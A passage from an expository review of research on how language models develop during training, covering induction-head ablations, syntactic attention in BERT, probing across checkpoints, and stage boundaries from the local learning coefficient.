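The ablations give more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of them on the small models, removing one head at a time at every checkpoint. For each ablation, they ran the model once and stored its attention patterns, then ran it again with the same patterns but with one head's output set to zero. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They also recorded how the losses on 10,000 tokens changed over the transition, and found that removing an induction head tended to reverse that change.

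This procedure measures only what a head contributes to the content that later components read. A previous-token head mainly affects where a later head attends, and the procedure removes that effect by holding attention patterns fixed, so the ablations probably understate the head's importance. In models with layers of neurons, in-context learning may also come from interactions between the neurons and the heads, so the researchers called the ablation evidence for those models only suggestive. They did no ablations on the six larger models because of the cost. Their broader hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and the evidence for it is correlation and the resemblance between large models and small ones.

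The in-context learning score, which compares a model's predictions at positions 50 and 500, levelled off at about the same value in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion weights, although the large model predicts tokens better at every position. Most of the large model's advantage arises within the first ten tokens, so the score misses it. Removing most heads other than induction heads improved the score. The researchers attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that the context can help predict. A flat score therefore doesn't prove that in-context learning has stopped changing, nor does an improving score prove that it has improved.

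A high prefix-matching score doesn't fully describe a head either. In the 13-billion-weight model, one head with a score of 0.85 attended from words in one language to the matching place in an earlier translation, and its copying score was only 0.20. Another, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94, matched lines by their pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, rather than by exact words. In a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported testing simple descriptions of heads in two-layer attention-only models by replacing the heads' attention with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact matching of "A B … A" plus attention to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches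 on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, considered the evidence for induction heads robust but noted that little was known about how they emerge or how varied they are. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* traces how they emerge in models trained on sequences where each token depends on the one before, with probabilities that the model must infer from the sequence. The models first predicted every token as equally likely, then used how often each token had occurred so far, and then switched rapidly to the correct rule, which uses how often each token had followed the current one. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solutions delay the correct one, so a late transition may reflect a competing solution as well as the difficulty of the skill. Scores for induction heads also serve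 as a reference for skill-agnostic detectors, since some stages found with the local learning coefficient coincide with changes in these scores.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues tracked a structure that earlier researchers had found in trained BERT models, where some attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as linking an adjective to its noun. They call this syntactic attention structure. To score it, they predict for each head that a word's grammatical parent is the word with the strongest attention to or from it. The score is the share of all words whose parent is predicted correctly, using the best head for each relation. They computed it on 1,000 newspaper articles already annotated for grammar.

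In every training run, BERT's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score spiked at the start of this drop, and the score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose during its later part. A general measure, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy, fell steeply just before the attention score spiked, rose until the BLiMP score began to rise, and then declined again.

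The penalty on syntactic attention was an extra term in the loss:

L = L(masked words) + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words i and j, and γ is the largest attention weight any head places between them, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalises such attention and a negative λ rewards it. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers briefly trained each model further before testing it. The scores below were measured after 100,000 steps and averaged over three runs.

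| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities, but the table supports a weaker claim. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the model under a constant penalty kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. The penalty removed the sudden rise and part of the ability, and the model learned the rest in other ways. The penalty also discourages all attention between linked words, whatever its purpose. The researchers accept that the cause might be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

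Models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse. Across the 25 public MultiBERTs runs, the attention score did not correlate with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. A threshold could explain both results. In the rewarded models, BLiMP accuracy turned upward before the attention score had levelled off, so a moderate amount of syntactic attention may be enough, and runs that had all passed that amount would show no correlation.

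The effect of the penalty depended heavily on when it ended. After a brief early penalty, the attention score spiked sooner and higher than in normal training, although the small improvement in loss shown in the table faded with longer training. When the penalty lasted much longer, the score never spiked, even after the penalty ended. Models did worst on every measure when the researchers lifted the penalty during the break near step 6,000, when a model trained under it was learning its alternative to syntactic attention. A curve from an ordinary run could not have shown that the structure had a limited period in which to form.

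### Probes across checkpoints

Probes extend this tracking to properties that no known head or circuit represents. In an early study, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, from scratch and applied a range of probes for different kinds of knowledge to checkpoints saved during training. They chose probes that add few or no parameters so that success would reflect what the model had learned. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, RoBERTa did well on most of the linguistic benchmarks early in training, while more complex tasks took longer.

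Public checkpoints now let researchers do such studies without training a model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers 37 early checkpoints of the openly released model OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. The study trained four linear probes on each checkpoint's activations. The probes for moral content and sentiment used examples that differ in a single token, and their accuracy levelled off near 0.97. The probes for syntax and for moral meaning that depends on how words combine need information from several tokens, and their accuracy levelled off near 0.77. The study defines the onset of a property as the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. By that definition, morally loaded words became detectable first, and moral meaning that depends on how words combine became detectable later.

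The order is plausible, but defining onset as reaching 0.70 accuracy biases the result toward it. If guessing scores 0.50, a probe that levels off at 0.97 reaches 0.70 after 43% of its total gain, while one that levels off at 0.77 needs 74%. Even if both probes' accuracy rose along logistic curves with the same midpoint and time constant, their onsets would be 1.35 time constants apart. With a time constant of 1,000 steps, that gap is 1,350 steps, which is more than the spacing between checkpoints. Defining onset as the point where each probe reaches half of its own final gain would remove this bias.

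Averaging accuracy over layers can also hide learning. A property that became perfectly readable in six layers and stayed at chance in the other ten would average 0.69 and never count as having emerged. Accuracy near a ceiling has little room to rise, so a property may keep changing during training while its curve stays flat at 0.97.

### When the probe does the learning

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task that the language model has not. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. The researcher gives every word a random but fixed label, so that "lamb" might always be class 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model has had no reason to learn these random labels, so accuracy on the control task shows how much the probe can do by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control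 task.

This correction can reverse the apparent direction of learning. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for inflection and for lemmas (the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked"). In OLMo, lemma accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than in the finished model, which by itself would suggest that training erased the information. But selectivity rose steadily, so accuracy on the control task must have fallen even faster. For example, if lemma accuracy fell from 90% to 80% while control accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, selectivity, the difference between them, would rise from 30 to 50 points.

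According to the study, a maturing model moves away from the surface identity of words and suppresses irrelevant correlations. The curves are consistent with this but do not establish it. A barely trained network passes on much of its input unchanged, so a probe can succeed on early checkpoints by recognising the word. Later layers and later checkpoints mix in more context, which makes the word harder to recognise, whether the probe's labels are real or random. In Pythia, lemma accuracy fell with both depth and training, while inflection accuracy stayed high. Dating a transition from a selectivity curve therefore also requires the control curve, because a change in selectivity may come entirely from the control.

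Researchers can also limit what the probe is able to learn, as Liu and colleagues did, or test it on material unlike its training set. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* takes the second approach for moral meaning at OLMo-2 1B's final checkpoint. The probe learned from three types of sentence construction and then classified a fourth. It scored 0.848 on average, compared with 0.858 on new examples of the first three. A classifier that used only which words occur scored 0.598, so memorised vocabulary cannot explain most of the probe's success.

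### Readable but unused

Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Attention patterns have the same limitation, since a head can attend to a word without affecting the answer. To find out whether the information or the attention affects the answer, researchers have to change the model.

Trott and a co-author studied, at successive training checkpoints, how Pythia models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured behaviour by how well the similarity between a model's representations of the word in two contexts predicted people's judgements of how related the meanings were. This measure began to rise at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, in every model they tested. To track the mechanism, they measured each head's attention from the ambiguous word to the word that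 determines its meaning. In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, two of the four heads in the third layer attended more to that word as the behavioural measure rose.

The researchers then ablated the heads that attended to the deciding word and compared the effect on performance with that of ablating other heads. Early in training, the ablations made no difference, as expected before the model had learned the skill. Later, they reduced performance but did not eliminate it. The reduction was smallest in the larger models, where several heads had similar functions.

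Trott declines to call these "disambiguation heads". When the researchers varied the sentences, the heads in the smaller models were fragile, which suggests that they perform a simple operation such as attending to the previous word. In "marinated lamb", the previous word happens to determine the meaning of "lamb", so a previous-token head could appear to be disambiguating. Heads in the larger models were more robust to changes in the position or part of speech of the deciding word.

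Chen and colleagues argue that ablating a structure in a finished model can mislead in another way. The structure may matter early in training and later become vestigial, but remain so entangled with other components that removing it still does damage. A researcher could then conclude that the network relies on the structure when the network is only fragile. Ablating at every checkpoint reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since each test still disrupts a network that had no chance to adapt. Suppressing the structure throughout training lets the network adapt, which is why the experiment with the attention penalty is more informative about BERT's grammar. But suppression requires a full training run for each condition, and the structure must be defined precisely enough to penalise.

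### Thresholds and sudden jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abrupt improvements in language models come from all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A researcher who saw only the scores would report a sudden new ability, although the model's accuracy on each token improved at a constant rate.

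The standard check is to repeat the measurement with a score that gives partial credit. When Chen and colleagues did this, the breaks they had found in BERT still appeared. They replaced the share of correctly identified parents with the amount of attention on grammatical neighbours. For BLiMP, they used p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities BERT assigns to the correct and incorrect sentences.

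The attention version answers the objection well. The BLiMP version is less decisive because its ratio flattens at both ends and changes quickly only when p and q are close. When p is 100 times q, the ratio is already 0.99 and can barely rise further. The logarithm of p/q would have no such ceiling.

The objection is weaker against the induction results. The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights, and the in-context learning score is a difference between losses. Both changed abruptly, even though neither depends on a cutoff for counting an answer as correct.

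Some abilities appear abruptly even under a continuous score, but they may depend on skills that improve gradually. Chen and colleagues cite a chess task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, in which the model must find a move that gives checkmate. Only large models could do it, but smaller ones had been improving steadily at proposing legal moves. Here the jump in checkmates was real, and a score for legal moves would have shown the progress leading up to it.

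## Stage boundaries from loss-landscape geometry, compared with known skills

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides training into stages without first choosing a skill to measure, whereas researchers could score syntactic attention and induction heads because they already knew which structures to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained two small transformers, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at checkpoints throughout training, and used the shape of the LLC curve to place the boundaries between stages. They then looked for changes in behaviour or structure that might account for the stages. They found an interpretation for eight of the ten stages, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

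### What the local learning coefficient measures

In a loss landscape, each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Around a low point, some changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, some raise it slowly, and some have no effect on it, for instance because no later component uses the output they change. A landscape is degenerate when many directions of change in the weights raise the loss slowly or not at all.

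The LLC expresses this as a volume. Take a low point w* and a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings in the ball whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m, the multiplicity, equals 1 in the simplest cases. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings remain almost as good as w*. Three landscapes with two weights show how this works:

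- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area only 10 times smaller, so λ = ½.
- If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, both weights matter, but very little close to the minimum. The area is proportional to √ε, so again λ = ½.

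In sums like these, each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, each quartic direction adds ¼, and each unused direction adds nothing, so the LLC is roughly half the effective number of weights. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has 3,355,016 weights, so its LLC would be about 1.68 million if every weight were an independent quadratic direction.

Steepness doesn't affect the LLC. The valley of 100w₁² + 100w₂² is much narrower than the valley of w₁² + w₂², but λ is 1 for both because the factor of 100 changes c, not the rate of shrinkage. More generally, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the point. Such a change can alter measures of curvature.

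### What the sampler does

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues therefore introduced an estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023):

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*) )

The term ℓₙ(w*) is the loss of the checkpoint on n training examples, and E[ℓₙ(w)] is the average loss of weight settings w that a sampler draws from around the checkpoint. The probability of drawing a setting is proportional to

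exp( −nβ · ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

The inverse temperature β always appears multiplied by n, and the product nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. The localisation strength γ sets how strongly it favours points near the checkpoint.

The sampler uses stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, starting from the checkpoint's weights. At each step it moves slightly downhill on a small batch of data, moves slightly back towards the checkpoint, and adds a little random noise to every weight. It records the loss along the way. Where most directions are steep, the noise keeps pushing the weights uphill and the average loss is high. Where many directions are flat, the noise raises the loss only a little. Without the pull towards the checkpoint, a quadratic direction would add ½ to the estimate however steep it was, and a quartic direction would add ¼, which matches the LLC.

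The pull changes this. Suppose the loss along one direction is h·w²/2, where h is the curvature and w the distance from the checkpoint. From the formula above, the direction then adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. With these settings, a direction with curvature 4.6 adds ¼ to the LLC estimate instead of the full ½, and one with curvature 0.05 adds about 1% of that ½. So the estimate, unlike the LLC itself, depends partly on curvature. It can rise because training constrains a new direction or because a weakly constrained direction becomes more curved.

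The estimates also take a lot of compute. At each checkpoint of the language model, the researchers ran 20 chains of 200 sampling steps. Estimating the whole curve took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about six for training the model. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They also reset the random seed at every checkpoint so that all checkpoints used the same batches and noise. This made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

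### From a curve to boundaries

The reason for expecting stages comes from singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which describes how Bayesian inference behaves in degenerate models. A Bayesian learner does not follow one path through the weights. It spreads probability over all settings and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, most of the probability lies in the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

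F = n · ℓ + λ · log n

where ℓ is the region's loss and λ its LLC. For example, suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 5 higher. The more complex solution has the lower free energy once 0.01·n exceeds 5·log n, at about 4,170 examples. Around that point, the probability moves from the simpler solution to the more complex one, so the loss falls and the LLC rises.

Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, since ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. Their main precedent is *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a study of small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input). In that study, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues expected larger models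 to change more gradually, with brief pauses between changes, so they looked for plateaus.

They first fitted a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. They then computed the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step and placed a boundary wherever that slope was approximately zero. The slope passes through zero at a peak or trough but may only come close at a pause in a longer rise or fall, so they accepted a point if the slope's absolute value was at a local minimum and below a chosen tolerance.

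The LLC changes more slowly late in training, and measuring its slope in log time corrects for this. The slope in log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so a rise of 1 per 1,000 steps is a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. Without this correction, much of late training could look like one long plateau.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the choice between time and log time, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement. Four of the eight internal boundaries are peaks or troughs, which would exist at any tolerance and in either time or log time. The other four are pauses, which a stricter tolerance could remove.

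### Conditions that training does not meet

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler may therefore move to nearby weights with lower loss, which can bring the average loss below the checkpoint's own and make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues prevent this with a strong pull towards the checkpoint, and report stable estimates throughout training. They have no theoretical explanation for why these estimates should be meaningful away from a minimum, but suggest that the procedure may give the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point.

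The same problem had occurred in the toy-model study. At critical points with relatively high loss, a badly chosen step size let the sampler move to a different solution with lower loss. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains, and the researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of critical points.

The theoretically recommended value of nβ is also n/log n, or about 75,600 for the 1,048,576 examples in the regression model's sampling set. Hoogland and colleagues used 66.7, which corresponds to a much higher temperature, because large values require tiny steps and very long chains. At 66.7, the sampler accepts weights with a much higher loss, so the estimate describes the loss landscape at a far coarser scale than the limit in the definition.

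The theory also assumes independent examples, but the training loss adds up predictions from overlapping parts of the same sequence. When the researchers compared the two versions on the regression model, the order of the checkpoints did not change, and the values were nearly identical except at the last checkpoint.

Nobody has proved that the sampler converges to the right answer, even at a true minimum. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of such samplers, calls their empirical success an open theoretical problem. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that the fast sampler agreed with a slower standard one on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. That test started from known true weights, so it does not show whether the sampler is accurate at checkpoints in the middle of training.

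### Ten stages in two models

The language model is a transformer with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, and no neuron layers. Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads in this kind of model. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, using a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

The regression model is a two-layer transformer with 51,717 weights, trained for 500,000 steps. Each prompt is built from a hidden list of four numbers, t. The model sees inputs x, each also a list of four numbers, with answers y = t·x plus noise, and must predict the answer for the next x. Since every prompt has a new t, the model can do well only by working out t from the examples.

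The table gives the changes over each stage. An LLC change of +26.4 corresponds to about 53 extra quadratic directions.

| Stage | Steps | LLC | Test loss | Measure that moved | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Distance from two-token statistics reached its minimum | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | Removing position information began to hurt; scores for common three- and four-token sequences improved | Learns common sequences and uses position |
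| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | Previous-token scores of two first-layer heads rose | First half of the induction circuit; LLC fall unexplained |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | Prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose; in-context learning score improved | Second half of the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | None | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | −0.32 | Average size of predictions fell to its minimum | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
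| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | −2.21 | In-context learning score improved | Learns to infer t from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | −0.07 | Errors on unusually large inputs grew; many normalisation weights went to zero | Specialises to typical inputs; simplification is a conjecture |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | −0.05 | The loss of normalisation weights spread to earlier layers | As for LR3 |
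| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | −0.029 | None | None found |

The match at the end of LM1 is among the best, because two separate measures change at that boundary. One compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows the current one in the training data. The model came closest to these frequencies around the boundary, 0.3 nats above the best possible score (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The other is an ablation. Setting the positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each token's place in the sequence, to zero made almost no difference to the loss until the boundary and raised it afterwards. Even so, this boundary is one of the four pauses, and Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary may have made it more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, each pair of tokens is rarer.

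The stage boundaries match the development of the induction circuit less closely. The previous-token scores of the two first-layer heads rose through both LM3 and LM4, so the boundary between those stages at step 8,500 does not mark the end of that change. Some first-layer heads also began to attend more to the previous token in LM2. Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads had already begun to read from the directions in which first-layer heads write. The circuit was therefore forming thousands of steps before the prefix-matching scores rose. LM4 covers roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at 2.5 to 5 billion, so these token counts do not carry over from one training setup to another.

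LM3 is puzzling because the LLC fell while the model was forming part of a new mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but they did not test this. In LM5 the LLC rose by only 1.77, although the loss fell by 0.34, almost as much as in LM4. The model evidently kept learning for 33,000 steps, but none of the measures showed what it learned. Unlike the other stages, LM5 and LR5 end only because training ended.

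In the regression model, the first two stages follow a familiar order. The average hidden list is zero, so a model that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero. The average squared prediction reached a minimum of about 0.1 slightly after LR1 ended. Models trained on a fixed set of hidden lists, whose average was not exactly zero, came closer to the best prediction for that average than to zero, which supports the reading that the model first learns the typical task.

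The argument for LR3 and LR4 is less direct. Layer normalisation rescales a model's activations and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Many of these weights went to zero, although the training had no weight decay. When one is zero, the later weights that act on its dimension have little or no effect on the output, so the landscape should become more degenerate and the LLC should fall. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. Their theoretical arguments assume an exact collapse, but in most layers the weights became small without reaching zero. The behavioural change fits the dates only loosely, since errors on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance grew between steps 75,000 and 130,000, in the second half of LR3.

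Some changes have no matching stage boundary. At about step 23,000, in the middle of LR2, the model stopped improving at using the later examples in a prompt but kept improving on the early ones. Hoogland and colleagues say that their list of changes is incomplete and that they expect only large-scale changes to produce plateaus in the LLC.

### What the coefficient adds to the loss curve

The LLC estimate can change because the checkpoint's loss changes or because the average loss of the sampled weights changes, and the numbers in the table can be used to separate the two. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the average loss of the sampled weights minus the loss of the checkpoint. The estimate therefore rises if the checkpoint improves while the sampled weights do not, and falls if the sampled weights improve more than the checkpoint.

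In LR1 the estimate rose by 21.4. Dividing this by 66.7 gives 0.32, which is also how much the test loss fell. In LR2 the same calculation gives 2.23, and the loss fell by 2.21. The sampled weights therefore performed about equally badly throughout both stages, and the LLC curve was close to an upside-down copy of the loss curve. This agrees with the researchers' observation that the boundaries at the ends of LR1 and LR2 are clearly visible in the loss. Because the sampled weights' performance barely changed, they were on average no better at step 40,000 than the untrained network, unless the estimate was negative at the start, and so they hardly fit the definition's description of "nearby low-loss weights".

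In LR3 and LR4, by contrast, the checkpoint's loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05, while the average loss of the sampled weights fell by about 0.25 and 0.71. The model became much less sensitive to random disturbance without becoming much more accurate. The loss curve would not have shown this change, which fits the conjecture about weights that had stopped mattering.

In the language model, the calculation gives a mixed result. LM4, the stage with the clearest link to a known mechanism, resembles the early regression stages. Its LLC estimate divided by nβ rose by 0.40, and its loss fell by the same amount. In LM3, the loss fell by about 0.25 at the sampled weights and by 0.18 at the checkpoint, which produced the small fall in the LLC. This describes the fall but does not explain why the model became more robust just as the induction circuit began to form. These comparisons are approximate because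 the loss changes come from held-out data, while the estimator uses batches from its own sampling set.

### How much the matches prove

Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and they could choose among many measures. A model changes in many ways during any long interval of training, so some measure will probably move in each stage even if the boundaries are meaningless. A match is stronger evidence when a measure changes direction at a boundary, as at the end of LM1, than when it only rises somewhere between two boundaries. Testing whether the agreement exceeds chance requires a separate calculation.

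The measures used on the language model were not new either. The previous-token, prefix-matching and in-context learning scores all follow Olsson and colleagues, and Hoogland and colleagues chose the same architecture to allow a comparison. Simple two-token statistics were also an obvious candidate, because earlier work had shown that a model with no attention layers learns them. The language model result is therefore a validation, in which a detector with no information about induction heads placed boundaries around the period when they formed. The collapse of the normalisation weights is closer to a discovery, because there was no standard score for that change.

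The researchers call their evidence for a link between degeneracy and development suggestive and leave the question of cause to future work. They did not intervene on the LLC, whereas the BERT experiments included a penalty on syntactic attention. A third factor, such as the overall speed of learning, could produce both the plateaus and the changes in the scores.

The boundaries reproduce in further training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language-model runs, so the fall in LM3 is unlikely to have been a random fluctuation in one run. In three of the runs, LM5 split into two stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers draw no conclusion from the split. All five regression runs showed LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. However,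 the extra runs share an architecture and a data source, and the researchers did not repeat their search for what happened between the boundaries.

The researchers also compared the LLC with the curvature of the loss, which they measured using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For the regression model, they tracked the Hessian's trace (the total curvature) and its largest eigenvalues (the curvature in the steepest directions). The curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose again. By the researchers' count, three of the four boundaries could not be detected from the Hessian.

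That comparison treats the LLC boundaries as the correct answer. The curvature's first turn, at about step 20,000, is close to when the model stopped getting better at using later examples, a change that the LLC boundaries missed. One match is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two measures may detect different changes, rather than curvature simply being a worse detector.

### An alternative to progress measures

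Hoogland and colleagues describe the LLC as a "setting-agnostic, 'unsupervised' alternative" to progress measures such as those of Barak and Nanda. They write that both can reveal changes that are not visible in the loss, but that the LLC does not require knowing the mechanism in advance, only interpreting the result afterwards.

Researchers can estimate the LLC during training because, unlike the restricted loss, it requires nothing from the finished network. Locating a stage boundary still requires later checkpoints, since a pause or peak in the LLC curve is recognisable only after the curve has moved past it. A rising LLC also does not identify which mechanism is forming, whereas a falling restricted loss does.

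The method is "setting-agnostic" in that it needs no named skill, but its sampler still needs tuning. Hoogland and colleagues chose different sampler settings for their two models, and they warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a follow-up on the same regression task as Hoogland and colleagues' study, used a localisation strength of 0.01, compared with 13.3 in that study, and some chains in its calibration runs diverged. Weaker localisation makes the estimate sensitive to much flatter directions, so the absolute LLC values from the two studies are not comparable.

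*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) more directly examines errors in estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC). It first adds random noise to the measured loss on toy landscapes with known answers, using exact gradients to drive the sampler so that no other noise interferes. It then turns to training runs that are away from equilibrium, where researchers most want to use the LLC but its theory gives the least support.

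*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the stages LM1 to LM5 as its reference timeline but still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined. Researchers have also computed the LLC for single attention heads and for particular kinds of data, which narrows down where a change occurs. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same theory to predict that a training example's influence on the model will peak at the transitions between stages. Measuring these peaks could check LLC boundaries without relying on a researcher to choose a skill score after seeing the boundaries, although the check would share the theory's assumptions.

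*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best achievable reward, and finds that regret falls in steps while the estimated LLC rises in steps. The free-energy argument predicts this pattern when a model moves to a better but more complex solution, but it does not fully explain why the LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. A lower LLC at the same loss reduces the free energy, yet an ideal Bayesian learner would have favoured the simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

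## Grouping examples by when their loss falls

The LLC curve has only one value per checkpoint, so you can't tell from a boundary in it which data the model has just learned to predict. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), records the loss on each of several thousand monitored tokens during training and divides every change in that loss among chosen directions in the weights. It then clusters the tokens whose losses fall at similar times along the same direction, and the researcher names the skills afterwards.

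### Why the time of the fall is not enough

A simpler method would ignore the directions and group tokens by when their loss falls. The logistic fits of Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work. They compared the same tokens across three runs with different random seeds and found that each token's loss fell at about the same time in every run, so the timing depends mostly on the token.

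They also used the timing to choose training data. They trained a reference model of 290 million weights, estimated learning times for a billion tokens, and ranked texts by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training from step 2,000 with more text from the top of the ranking and less from the bottom. Although they selected the texts by timing alone, the validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

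Timing is less useful for finding skills because a model may learn two skills at once, which puts their tokens in the same group. A single token may also need several skills that the model learns at different times. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. They compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several.

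The researchers warned that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per model size. Wang and colleagues repeated their runs, which makes noise a less likely explanation for drops over training steps. However, their fits allow each token only one main drop, so they cannot show whether a second skill contributed.

### Clustering by gradient

Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a fully trained model, the smallest Pythia, which has 19 million weights outside its embedding layers. For each of 10,000 tokens, they computed the gradient, a list of how much the loss on that token would change if each weight changed slightly. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used these angles to sort the tokens into 400 clusters.

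Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, and the tokens were different numbers. Most clusters involved a single repeated token, but the model was usually predicting it for a consistent reason.

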